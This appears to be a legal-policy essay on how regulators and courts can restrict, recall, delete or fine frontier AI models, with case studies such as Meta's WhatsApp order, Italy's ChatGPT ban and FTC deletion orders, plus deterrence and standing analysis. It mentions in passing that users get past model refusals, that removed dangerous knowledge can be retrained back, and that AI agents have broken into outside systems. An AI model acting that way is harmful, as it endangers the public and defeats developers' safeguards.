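Italy's competition authority was already investigating Meta AI's prominent place in WhatsApp. On November 25 it widened the case to the new terms and began a procedure for interim measures. Meta had seven days to respond in writing and request a hearing, according to PPC Land's *Italy opens antitrust probe into Meta over WhatsApp AI chatbot exclusion* (2025). The authority adopted its order on December 22, 27 days after starting the procedure. It found that Meta's conduct appeared to be an abuse of a dominant position and could seriously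 and irreparably harm competition before the investigation ended, according to the Italian Competition Authority's *A576* (2025). It ordered Meta to suspend the terms immediately, but only for their effects in Italy.

The European Commission took longer. It opened an investigation in December 2025 and sent Meta formal objections in February 2026. In March, Meta let rival AI assistants back onto WhatsApp for a fee. The Commission then sent further objections, and PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants* (2026) records a hearing on May 5. On June 9 the Commission found that the fee was, at first sight, equivalent to the old ban. The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) reports that Meta had five working days to restore free access on the old terms. If Meta disobeys, it risks a fine of up to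 10% of its annual turnover, plus daily penalties.

This was only the second such order under the current competition regulation, after one against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019. Houthoff's *A rare show of force* (2026) describes the power as historically underused. One reason is that in 2001 an EU judge suspended an interim order against IMS Health, a seller of pharmaceutical sales data, and the Commission later withdrew the order.

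Meta called the WhatsApp decision "regulatory overreach" (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). It argued that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that their traffic strained its systems, and that the fee gave them real access. The Commission rejected these arguments (MLex, *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*). Meta's lawyers at Slaughter and May (2026) appealed to the General Court in August. The appeal does not suspend the order unless the court agrees, and the order can last until June 2029.

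Ribera (2026), in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, stressed that Meta only had to go back to what it had been doing and did not have to build anything. This is a large part of why the order could be so quick. By contrast, an order to make a model safe would often require engineering that nobody yet knows how to do.

The assistants' safety was not a factor in either decision. Both orders gave chatbots, including ChatGPT, a wider audience. If one of the readmitted assistants had been helping people with pathogens, Meta could not have used that to defend a ban on all its rivals, and a competition authority could not have used interim measures to remove that assistant on safety grounds.

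### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On March 20, 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, learned of it from the press, according to its *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). On March 30, its president temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. According to Il Foglio (2023), he could do this alone in an emergency, but the ban would lapse unless the four-member board confirmed it within a month. The board confirmed it on April 8.

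A hosted chatbot processes personal data in almost every conversation, so OpenAI had little choice but to block Italian users. Anyone with a virtual private network could still get around the block. OpenAI executives met the board by video on April 5.

The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine requirements, seven of which OpenAI had to meet before the ban was lifted. The company had to:

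- publish a notice explaining how it used people's data for training, and show it to users before they registered
- give people tools to object to the use of their data, and to correct false statements about themselves or, if correction was technically impossible, have the data erased
- stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data
- ask users' ages when the service came back, and later introduce proper age checks
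- run an information campaign in the Italian media.

ChatGPT returned on April 28. None of the requirements concerned what the model could do, so if it had been able to guide someone through making a pathogen in March, it could still have done so in May for any user who declared that they were an adult.

The Garante opened formal proceedings in January 2024, and on November 2 it fined OpenAI €15 million. It found, among other things, that OpenAI had not reported the leak and had trained its models without first identifying a legal basis. It also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month publicity campaign because it considered that the company had not carried out the earlier one. OpenAI appealed, and in March 2025 a court in Rome suspended the fine on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full amount.

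On March 18, 2026, the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision because the Garante had lost authority over the case before deciding it. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary four days after the leak, and Ireland's data-protection authority recognised it as OpenAI's EU base on February 15, 2024. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", that made Ireland the lead authority for cross-border cases. The Garante argued that Ireland's role covered only continuing violations, and that it could still punish violations OpenAI had completed earlier. The court held that a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless the original authority has already made its final decision. It reasoned that otherwise a judge would have to examine the violations in detail to determine which authority could investigate them.

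The court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) expects Ireland to take up that question. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) is more doubtful, citing Ireland's record of slow enforcement against large technology companies. Three years after the leak, the temporary ban had achieved more than the final decision, because the case had produced little beyond the changes OpenAI made in the spring of 2023 to get the ban lifted.

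The Garante could still impose a similar ban today. Article 66 of the GDPR lets any national authority take urgent measures to protect people in its own country, even when another authority leads the case, but these can last at most three months.

### The Tesla recall

In ordinary product law, a recall brings back products that people already have, and a withdrawal stops the remaining stock from reaching them. A software recall doesn't require anyone to return the product. In December 2023, for example, Tesla recalled just over two million cars, nearly all those it had sold in the United States, by sending them an update.

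The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system in August 2021, after cars using it had run into parked emergency vehicles. It concluded that the system's controls might not do enough to keep drivers attentive. NHTSA can order a recall if it finds a safety defect and has given the manufacturer a chance to respond, but manufacturers usually act before NHTSA orders them to. Tesla disagreed with the analysis but agreed to a recall, updating the system to make its warnings more prominent and add checks on driver attention.

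In April 2024, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because some cars had crashed after receiving the update. The agency also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse it.

A frontier model that runs only on its developer's servers is easier to update than a fleet of cars, since the developer can replace it for every user at once. The defect is similar to the one in the cars, because much of the danger comes from foreseeable misuse by the person in control. But a regulator may accept an update as a fix long before anyone can tell whether it works. NHTSA could count crashes, but if a model's new filter fails against one determined attacker, there may be no earlier, smaller accidents to learn from.

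### Restriction and recall under the AI Act

*Article 93* of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model to restrict the model's supply, withdraw it or recall it "where necessary and appropriate". Under the same condition, the Commission can ask the provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of an EU representative. It can also ask the provider to reduce a systemic risk if the AI Office's evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern.

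Although the measure is called a "request", a provider that ignores one can be fined. The Commission does not need a judge's permission to make a request, but the provider can challenge it in the EU courts. The Commission can also hold a structured dialogue with the provider first. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. Most cases will probably end this way, because companies would rather write their own safeguards than have officials write them.

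The drafting is uneven. The first kind of measure leaves out the safety duties in Article 55. The text also requires an evaluation before the Commission can request a safeguard, but not before it can request a recall. A court would probably still expect solid evidence for a recall, because EU law requires such measures to be proportionate.

Article 93 does not provide for a separate temporary order like the one against Meta. A recital, reproduced by Springlex (2024), gives providers the procedural rights in the EU's market-surveillance regulation. Those rights normally include at least ten working days to respond, but an authority can act before hearing from the provider when health or safety makes the matter urgent. The Commission could therefore plausibly restrict a model within days in an emergency. It would do better to have an evaluation ready, which is one more reason the AI Office's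 small staff matters.

This is the only order compared here that directly addresses frontier risk. But it applies only to the EU market, so a developer could comply by blocking European users and keep selling the same model everywhere else. That would give Europeans very little protection from a pathogen made elsewhere with the model's help, because it could still spread to Europe.

### Deleting a model

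Since 2019 the FTC has sometimes required companies to delete models as well as data. It reasons that a company that breaks the law to get data should not keep what it made from that data.

The FTC alleged that Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app called Ever, had misled users about face recognition and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. The company had combined millions of faces from users' photos with public datasets to develop face-recognition software. A 2021 settlement required it to delete the photos from closed accounts and any models or algorithms it had developed even partly with users' faces.

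The following year, WW (formerly Weight Watchers) settled a case over its weight-loss app Kurbo, which had collected information from children under 13 without proper parental consent. WW paid $1.5 million and agreed to delete the data and any algorithms derived from them.

The FTC's December 2023 case against Rite Aid went beyond how the company had obtained its data. The pharmacy chain had used face recognition in hundreds of stores from 2012 to 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters, and staff had followed, searched or accused customers whom the system wrongly matched. The FTC called this unfair because Rite Aid had not taken reasonable precautions. The settlement banned the company from using face recognition for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the images and any data, models or algorithms derived from them.

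All three companies agreed to their orders, so no court has tested how far the remedy goes against a company that contests it. The Supreme Court has ruled that section 13(b) does not cover repayment, and a developer could argue that deletion also takes away past gains. The FTC could answer that deletion is forward-looking, because it stops the company from continuing to use the product of its violation. Courts generally accept an FTC order that is reasonably related to the violation, and an order to delete a face-recognition model built mostly from misused face images fits that standard well.

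A frontier model fits badly. Suppose a developer unlawfully used 1 billion tokens of private messages in a training set of 15 trillion:

share of unlawful data = 1 billion ÷ 15 trillion ≈ 0.007%

A judge might well consider it disproportionate to destroy the whole model over the private messages. Such an order would fully remedy the privacy violation, but the developer could retrain without the messages, at great expense, and end up with a model just as capable in virology. Successor models are a harder question. Developers often use one model's output to train the next, so the FTC would have to decide whether the newer model is also derived from the private messages.

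European data-protection authorities claim a similar power. The European Data Protection Board's December 2024 opinion says they can order a company to erase unlawfully processed training data and, in serious enough cases, the model itself. The same developer could meet such an order in the same way.

### Breaking up a company

A competition authority's most drastic remedy is divestiture, an order to sell part of a business. US courts are wary of it. A judge ordered the break-up of Microsoft in 2000, but an appeals court threw out the order the next year, and the case ended with limits on Microsoft's conduct. In the EU, the Commission can order a structural change for an antitrust violation only if no equally effective conduct order exists or if such an order would burden the company more.

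The case over Google's search monopoly shows the same preference. The Justice Department sued in 2020 and later asked the court to make Google sell its Chrome browser. In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta refused, but he barred Google from exclusive distribution contracts, including those for its Gemini AI app, and ordered it to share some search data with competitors.

These remedies are meant to give customers more choice, so they can easily make a frontier risk worse. If a court split a developer into two companies and each needed the main model to compete, both would have to protect a set of the weights, and both would race to improve them. A conduct order that gave rivals access to a model would spread it further. Some divestitures might help a little, for instance by separating a developer from a cloud company that was pressing it to release models early, but the authority would still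 have to justify the sale by its effect on competition.

### Copied weights, internal models and stubborn defects

Once a developer has published a model's weights, an order against the developer does not stop other people from running the model. In January 2025, the Garante ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. DeepSeek's app had already disappeared from Italian app stores, but the company had published the weights of its R1 model ten days before the order. The order did not affect people who ran R1 on their own computers, which is a good result from a privacy regulator's point of view because those people send DeepSeek no data.

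A recall under Article 93 would work somewhat better. The provider would have to take down its official copies, and the Commission could approach other companies that had modified the model enough to become providers themselves. But the Commission could not find everyone who had downloaded the file. A US injunction has a similar limit, because it binds only the defendant, its agents and those who knowingly act together with them, not an unrelated person who has a copy. Stolen weights pose the same problem, since whoever holds them is unlikely to respond to the Commission.

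Internally deployed models are hard to restrict or withdraw for a different reason. Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* includes the AI Act's definition of making a model available on the market, which is to supply it in the EU for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity. If a model never leaves the company, there is no such supply to restrict or withdraw. One possible way around this for the Commission is Recital 97 of the Act, which excludes a provider's own model when the provider uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others. A developer whose unreleased model writes most of the code for its public products might find it hard to call that model inessential. This argument would be ambitious, since a recital cannot create obligations by itself.

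Privacy orders don't depend on a sale. Rite Aid never sold its face-recognition system and still had to delete the models, and the GDPR already applies during training. For a model used only inside a company, privacy authorities therefore have the most usable orders, but their remit has the least to do with weapons or loss of control. They would also have trouble checking compliance, since the FTC largely relies on a company's sworn statement that it has deleted everything.

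Defects that survive an update may be the hardest case. Users keep finding ways past models' refusals, and when developers have tried to remove the dangerous knowledge itself, researchers have repeatedly recovered it with a little further training. An enforceable order would have to name a concrete step, such as adding a particular filter or withdrawing the model from public use. A regulator can't solve the problem by ordering the developer to make the model "reasonably safe". The FTC's order against LabMD failed for vagueness because it demanded a reasonable data-security programme without telling the company what to do or stop doing.

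If no filter works, the only remaining option is to remove the model. The most practical way to do this might be to return users to the previous model, much as the Commission returned WhatsApp to its previous terms. The developer would lose some business, but most users would still have a capable assistant. This approach only works while the older model lacks the dangerous ability, which becomes less likely with each generation.

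## Fines and how they are calculated

A regulator can fine a developer even if nobody yet knows how to repair the model, because a fine, unlike an order, does not have to specify what to change. The legislature chooses the formula that determines the size of the fine. European laws mostly use a share of the company's worldwide turnover. American consumer-protection laws set an amount for each violation, and the first state laws on frontier models set ceilings of a few million dollars, regardless of the company's size.

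### Shares of worldwide turnover

The current text of the AI Act, given in the European Commission's *Article 101*, lets the Commission fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit therefore applies only to providers with a turnover below €500 million. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. A provider that took reasonable care but released a dangerous model would have a defence against a fine, though the Commission could still restrict the model.

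The maximum fine is the same for a missing document as for ignoring a risk of catastrophe. When setting the fine within that limit, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the violation. It must also take account of commitments under the Code of Practice, which gives companies a financial reason to sign. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

National authorities impose the fines under the other half of the Act. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XII*, a law firm's copy of the penalty rules, sets out ceilings of 7% of turnover or €35 million for a banned practice, and 3% or €15 million for most other violations. A company whose image generator breaks the new ban on sexual images therefore faces a higher ceiling than one whose model gives practical help with a pathogen. National fines also depend on the turnover of the "undertaking", which in EU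 competition law can mean a whole corporate group, whereas Article 101 mentions only the provider's turnover. A developer owned by a larger company could therefore argue under Article 101 that its parent's sales don't count.

The GDPR has a ceiling of 2% or €10 million for failures such as skipping a required impact assessment, and 4% or €20 million for more serious ones, such as having no legal basis for using the data. In EU competition law the ceiling is 10%, but the Commission starts from the sales that the violation affected. Its 2006 guidelines use roughly this formula:

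basic fine = up to 30% of a year's affected sales × years of violation

Suppose a dominant developer shut rivals out of a market for two years while selling €4 billion a year there. At a rate of 15%, the basic fine is 0.15 × €4 billion × 2 = €1.2 billion. The Commission then adjusts this for factors such as repeat offending and finally applies the 10% ceiling. The AI Act has no such formula, and the Commission has been able to fine model providers only since August 2026, so developers have little besides the Act's own ceiling to help them estimate a fine.

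### Amounts per violation

The text of the FTC Act on govinfo, the US government's publishing site, still shows a maximum civil penalty of $10,000 per violation. Agencies adjust these amounts for inflation, and eCFR's *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025), part of the online edition of federal regulations, lists the current maximum as $53,088. That figure did not rise in 2026 because a government shutdown had kept statisticians from producing the October 2025 inflation data, according to OMB's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, a memo from the White House budget office.

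State amounts are lower. California's Unfair Competition Law lets the attorney general and some local prosecutors seek up to $2,500 for each violation, according to Counsel Stack's *California Statutes § 17206*. New Mexico allows up to $5,000.

Each of these sums is small next to 3% of turnover, but a court may multiply it by thousands or millions of violations. The California statute does not define what counts as one violation, so judges decide in each case whether to count customers, advertisements or phone calls. If a company continuously disobeys an FTC order, the federal statute counts each day as a separate violation. A false claim that stayed on a developer's website for a year could therefore count as 365 violations or, if the court counted everyone who saw it, several million.

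### Fixed ceilings in the frontier-model laws

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Fines under SB 53 depend on the severity of the violation and can reach $1 million for each one (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*). From January 1, 2027, the RAISE Act allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*).

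Both statutes set fines "per violation", but the number of customers has little effect on the total. A violation is something the developer itself does or fails to do, such as not publishing a framework or not reporting an incident, and each unreported incident counts only once. A $1 million fine equals about 18 minutes of sales for a company with $30 billion in yearly turnover.

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that an amendment cut New York's maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. The amendment also limited these duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the same threshold as California's. A $1 million penalty is therefore less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any developer covered.

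Older safety law also caps fines at fixed amounts. The federal consumer-product safety statute, as printed on govinfo, limits civil penalties to $15 million for any related series of violations, before inflation adjustments. That limit would apply even to a manufacturer that sold ten million dangerous heaters, if the sales counted as one related series.

### Why the FTC usually cannot fine a first violation

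A company that breaks Section 5 for the first time normally owes no fine, however serious the deception. An overview by the FTC (2025) describes three situations in which the agency can ask a court for a civil penalty:

- The company has violated a final FTC order that already applied to it.
- It has violated an FTC rule, and it knew or should have known that the rule prohibited the conduct.
- It has done something that the FTC found unlawful in a contested case against another company, and it actually knew that the conduct was unlawful.

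In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay the FTC's best-known penalty, $5 billion, after the FTC accused it of violating a 2012 privacy order. That amount, which the Congressional Research Service's *Unfair or Deceptive Acts or Practices (UDAP) Enforcement Authority* also mentions, was about 9% of Facebook's revenue in the previous year. OpenAI and Anthropic are not under a comparable order, so the FTC could not fine them this way for a first false claim about safety.

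National Law Review's *How the FTC Calculates Monetary Civil Penalties for Rule Violations* (2026) lists examples of rules that carry penalties, including those on telemarketing, fake reviews and "Made in USA" labels. The children's privacy rule also carries penalties, which is why WW had to pay one in its first case over the Kurbo app. No FTC rule covers the safety of AI models. To write one, the agency would need reason to believe that the unfair or deceptive practice was "prevalent", which would be difficult to show in an industry with so few companies. It would also have to offer hearings with limited cross-examination.

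The FTC can send companies a Notice of Penalty Offenses, which lists practices it has already condemned in cases against other companies and makes it hard for a recipient to deny knowing about them. Those earlier cases must have ended in contested orders, but the FTC has settled most of its AI cases. The settlements saved time and secured changes, but the agency can't use them as a basis for fining the next company that does the same thing.

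### Refunds after AMG Capital

Until *AMG Capital*, court-ordered refunds made up for the FTC's weak fining power. In fiscal year 2019, its court cases produced $723.2 million in refunds and surrendered profits. AMG's lending business shows why refunds were useful. A customer who borrowed $300 seemed to owe $390, but the fine print renewed the loan automatically and could raise the total to $975.

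In the U.S. Supreme Court's *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021), Justice Stephen Breyer explained why Section 13(b) does not allow such refunds. The section refers only to injunctions, which govern future conduct, while a refund makes up for past harm. Two years after Section 13(b), Congress also passed Section 19, which allows refunds under strict conditions. Congress would have had little reason to write those conditions if the FTC could already get refunds without them.

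The FTC can still seek refunds under Section 19 of the FTC Act. If a company has broken an FTC rule, the agency can go straight to court. Otherwise it must first win an administrative case and wait for any appeals to end, then sue in federal court and show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. The FTC could probably show this if a developer advertised one test result while its files contained another, but customers might wait years for their money.

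### Agency penalties and the right to a jury

In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could not impose civil penalties for securities fraud in its own proceedings, because defendants in such cases have a right to a jury. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the remedy mattered most to the Court, because civil penalties are a punishment, and this kind of punishment was historically left to courts with juries. The SEC's claim also closely resembled common-law fraud.

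The *Jarkesy* ruling changes little for the FTC, which already has to go to court for a civil penalty. It matters more for any new AI regulator Congress might create. A fine for a false safety statement looks much like a penalty for fraud, so it would almost certainly require a jury. A fine for skipping a required biology test has no obvious common-law equivalent, and the Court has let agencies decide some cases of that sort themselves. But the Court warned in *Jarkesy* against reading this exception broadly, so Congress would take a risk by relying on it.

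On June 4, 2026, the Supreme Court voted eight to one to uphold a legally safer procedure for imposing fines. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had used it to order four mobile carriers to pay about $196 million in total for mishandling customers' location data. The Court approved the procedure because a company does not have to pay until the Justice Department wins a fresh jury trial. Until then, no interest accrues, and the FCC cannot hold the unpaid order against the company in other proceedings.

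Congress could copy this design for AI, but a well-funded developer would have good reason to refuse to pay and wait. The Justice Department might also decline to sue, as the Congressional Research Service notes. In the EU, the Commission itself decides on the fine, and the company must go to court to overturn it.

### One developer under each law

Suppose the developer that falsely advertised its safety tests has a yearly turnover of 30 billion, that five million of its Californian customers saw the claim and, for simplicity, that a euro is worth a dollar. The table shows the most the developer could owe under each law if an authority proved a violation, although the false claim alone would not violate all of them.

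| Law | Calculation | Nominal ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% × 30 billion | 0.9 billion |
| AI Act, banned practices | 7% × 30 billion | 2.1 billion |
| GDPR, serious violations | 4% × 30 billion | 1.2 billion |
| EU competition law | 10% × 30 billion | 3 billion |
| FTC Act, first violation of Section 5 | No civil penalty | 0 |
| FTC Act, violation of an existing order | $53,088 × 5 million | 265 billion |
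| California Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 × 5 million | 12.5 billion |
| SB 53 | One violation | 1 million |
| RAISE Act | One first violation | 1 million |

The federal figure of $265 billion is almost nine times the developer's yearly turnover, and no judge would impose it. If the court counted days instead of customers, the maximum fine for a year of disobedience would fall by a factor of more than 13,000, to about $19 million (365 × $53,088).

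How harsh California's consumer law is in practice depends on how much of the maximum penalty a court is willing to impose, so it may not be far harsher than the AI Act, as it appears to be in the table.

### Why actual penalties are smaller

Judges and agencies have to fit the penalty to the case. Federal judges setting penalties under the FTC Act must consider how blameworthy the company was, its record, its ability to pay and how the penalty would affect its ability to stay in business. California's consumer law has a similar list, which includes the defendant's assets. The US Constitution forbids excessive fines, and EU law requires fines to be proportionate.

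A judge can set a fine far below the maximum, as California's case against Ashford University shows. The online university misled prospective students for about a decade. According to Justia's *People v. Ashford University, LLC*, the trial court counted 1,243,099 violations and imposed $22,375,782, which an appeals court cut by $933,453 because some violations were too old. Severson's *People v. Ashford University, LLC (2024) 100 Cal.App.5th 485* gives the rate as $9 per misleading call. The trial court's total works out to $18 per violation, which is consistent with charging $9 under each of the two statutes Ashford violated. At $9 for each of its five million customers, the developer in the example would owe $45 million, or 0.36% of the maximum.

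Courts can impose much harsher penalties. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. At the same rate, the developer would owe $6.25 billion. But mesh had seriously injured many patients, and a judge might treat a misleading page about biology tests less severely if no one had yet been hurt.

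Juries can keep the maximum rate and reduce the count. In March 2026, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled the public about the safety of its platforms and had engaged in "unconscionable" practices. The state wanted the maximum of $5,000 for each of 207,800 monthly teenage users, on both counts, according to KANW's *Santa Fe jury awards New Mexico $375M in Meta child exploitation case* (2026):

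state's request = 207,800 × 2 × $5,000 ≈ $2.08 billion

jury's award = 37,500 × 2 × $5,000 = $375 million

The New Mexico Department of Justice also records 75,000 violations at the full rate. One juror told Newsday that the jury compromised on the number of teenagers affected, but she thought each child was worth the maximum penalty. Meta said it would appeal.

European authorities also tend to fine companies well below the legal maximum. In 2023 Ireland's data-protection authority fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending Europeans' data to the United States. This was about 1% of Meta's turnover, when the limit was 4%. In July 2026, The Next Web reports, the EU fined Google $1 billion under the Digital Markets Act, a competition-style law for the largest platforms that allows fines of up to 10% of turnover. The fine was roughly 0.25% of the turnover of Google's parent company, which is about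 $400 billion. President Trump still threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs over it, and the Commission will have to expect the same reaction if it fines an American AI developer.

Meta's $18 billion settlement with nearly every state is the clearest exception, and it is far larger than any single award discussed here. When dozens of states sue at once, each with its own penalty per violation, the combined maximum becomes so large that a company may pay a great deal to settle rather than risk jury verdicts, even if no court would ever impose that maximum.

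### When a fine deters

The economist Gary Becker set out the basic logic of deterrence in 1968. Suppose a company gains *G* by breaking the law and cares only about money. If it expects a fine *F* with probability *p*, the violation is unprofitable only when:

p × F > G

Suppose the false safety claim let the developer release its model three months early and earn an extra $500 million in profit. The largest possible fine under the AI Act is $0.9 billion, which would deter the developer only if the chance of being fined exceeded 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 56%. California's nominal ceiling of $12.5 billion would deter it at any probability above 4%. But at the Ashford rate the penalty would be $45 million, so the developer would be $455 million ahead even if it were certain to be fined. It would also come out ahead after paying SB 53's $1 million.

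A company that is fined may also lose customers, spend years in litigation or have to change its product. These costs can be larger than the fine, though investors don't always think so. Newsday reports that Meta's shares rose 5% in early after-hours trading following the $375 million New Mexico verdict. The company was worth about $1.5 trillion, so the verdict amounted to about 0.025% of its value.

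Low caps on fines are a particular problem for reporting duties. Suppose a developer discovers that its model has helped with a cyberattack, and its lawyers expect a public report to lead to $100 million in legal claims. If the only penalty for not reporting is $1 million, a company that thinks only about money will stay silent. A state attorney general could increase the company's potential liability by adding a consumer-protection claim, but would first have to find out about the incident.

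Supporters of low maximum fines can answer that the frontier-model laws are new and some of their duties are vague, so a company shouldn't risk ruin over a badly drafted report. Very large fines might also lead developers to write vaguer safety frameworks, because they would be liable for breaking any precise promise. These arguments support leniency for honest mistakes, but they do little to justify capping the penalty for deliberate concealment at $1 million, since the statutes already let penalties vary with severity.

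### Damage larger than the company

The deterrence condition fails in a different way when the possible damage exceeds everything the company owns. Return to the model that adds a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of an outbreak that kills 200,000 people. If each death counts as a loss of $13 million, roughly the value that US transport regulators use, the outbreak would cost $2.6 trillion. Suppose the developer is worth $300 billion, and that a court would certainly hold it responsible:

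expected harm to society = 0.001 × $2.6 trillion = $2.6 billion a year

expected loss to the company = 0.001 × $300 billion = $300 million a year

Suppose that a safeguard costing $400 million a year would remove the danger. The benefit to society would be well above that cost, but the developer would save money by going without the safeguard. Raising the maximum fine from $300 billion to $3 trillion would not change the developer's incentive, because the company cannot lose more than it has. Strict liability, which some proposals would impose on developers, would make it easier for victims to win their cases but wouldn't give the company more money to pay them. The calculation also overstates the law's deterrent effect, since after a real outbreak investigators might never establish which model had helped.

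Fines work better when they punish the missing safeguard before any outbreak. The developer gains $400 million a year by leaving the safeguard out, so the AI Act's maximum fine of $900 million is enough to deter it if the chance of receiving that fine exceeds 400 ÷ 900, or about 44%. The AI Office could plausibly make a fine that likely when it can check for the safeguard in documents, for example when a developer promised a filter and never installed it. This would be much harder for its few dozen evaluators if the filter exists but doesn't work, and the Commission would also have to prove that the developer had been at least negligent.

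## Who is allowed to bring a case

An authority that could halt or fine a developer may choose not to. The FTC's present leadership is wary of blaming AI companies for misuse, and the AI Office has only a few dozen people to evaluate frontier models. American courts seldom make an agency enforce the law. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death-row prisoners wanted the Food and Drug Administration to act against the drugs used in executions, and the Supreme Court held that judges normally can't review an agency's decision not to enforce. An injured person can't bring the FTC's case herself, because the FTC Act has no private right of action. She needs another law that lets her sue, and standing under it.

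### Future catastrophes in federal court

The US Constitution limits federal courts to actual disputes. A private plaintiff must show a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court could remedy.

The credit bureau TransUnion sold businesses a product that flagged customers whose first and last names matched those of someone on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. Sergio Ramirez, whom a car dealer turned away because of a false match, sued on behalf of 8,185 people. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that 1,853 of them could claim damages for the false alerts, because TransUnion had sent their reports to businesses. The other 6,332 could not, because their alerts had stayed in TransUnion's files, and the Court held that the risk of a lender seeing them was not by itself a concrete injury.

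Someone who fears that a frontier model will help a terrorist make a pathogen is in much the same position as those 6,332 people. *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) makes it harder for her to bring a case. The Court said that a future injury must be "certainly impending", though it accepted that a "substantial risk" had sometimes been enough. It also refused to rely on a chain of guesses about what other people would do. Her claim relies on such a chain, because the terrorist would have to choose this model, get past its filters, make the pathogen and release it.

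Her best argument starts from *TransUnion* itself. Although that case dealt with damages, the Court said in its opinion that a person exposed to a future harm can seek an injunction if the risk is "sufficiently imminent and substantial". Her lawyer would argue that whether a risk is substantial depends on the size of the harm as well as its probability. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), which let a state sue over greenhouse gases, the Court wrote that the "risk of catastrophic harm, though remote, is nevertheless real". It also cited a lower court's view that the more drastic the injury, the smaller the increase in probability a plaintiff has to show. If the model is already on sale, she is exposed now, even if the outbreak is years away. An injunction is also the only remedy of much use to her, since damages would come after the deaths and might exceed everything the developer owns.

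Federal courts have accepted some very small risks. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), an environmental group challenged a rule on an ozone-depleting pesticide that gave each person about a 1-in-200,000 lifetime chance of skin cancer. The group had nearly half a million members, so two to four of them would probably get cancer, and the appeals court in Washington, D.C., let it sue. Compare the model that adds a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of an outbreak killing 200,000 people. If all the victims were among 340 million Americans:

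one person's yearly risk = 0.001 × 200,000 ÷ 340 million ≈ 1 in 1.7 million

Over 50 years, the model gives each plaintiff about a 1 in 34,000 risk of injury, nearly six times the risk in the pesticide case. But the pesticide would almost certainly hurt a few people, while there is a 95% chance (0.999^50) that the model causes no outbreak in that time and hurts nobody. A judge who asks whether at least one plaintiff will probably be injured will treat the two cases very differently, even though the model is more dangerous to each plaintiff.

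The same appeals court took that stricter approach a year later. Public Citizen, a consumer group, had challenged a federal standard for tyre-pressure warnings as too weak. Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court and later the author of *TransUnion*, wrote that a plaintiff had to show both a substantially increased risk of harm and a substantial probability of harm after that increase. The court dismissed the case in 2008 because Public Citizen could not show this. *Massachusetts* is also an imperfect precedent for a private plaintiff, because the Court gave the state special treatment and found that it was already losing coastline.

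The argument for an injunction is therefore much stronger for cyberattacks than for pathogens. AI agents have already broken into outside computer systems, and an organisation they have attacked can reasonably say that they may do so again. The defendant could still object that rival developers' models pose the same danger, so an order against one company would not protect the organisation. *Massachusetts* is a fair answer to this objection, because the Court held that a remedy need only reduce a risk, not remove it.

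### Antitrust injury

Private antitrust plaintiffs can win three times their losses, but only if they show antitrust injury, meaning harm of the type that antitrust law was written to prevent. In *Brunswick v. Pueblo Bowl-O-Mat* (1977), a large maker of bowling equipment had taken over bowling centres that were behind on their payments. Rival centres sued, arguing that they would have earned more if the acquired centres had closed. The Supreme Court rejected the claim because the rivals had lost money to competition, which the law is meant to protect. The Court applied the same rule to injunctions in 1986.

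One odd result of this rule for AI is a proposed class action that four paying subscribers filed in California on September 18, 2026 (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down so that safety measures could catch up. The leaders of OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. The subscribers say this amounted to an illegal agreement, and that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable.

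Paying the same price for a worse product is a standard antitrust injury, so these subscribers can plausibly bring a case. Proving an agreement is harder, since executives can endorse an idea in public without committing to it. Amodei had asked for a narrow government waiver for safety discussions, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company did not need to wait for one.

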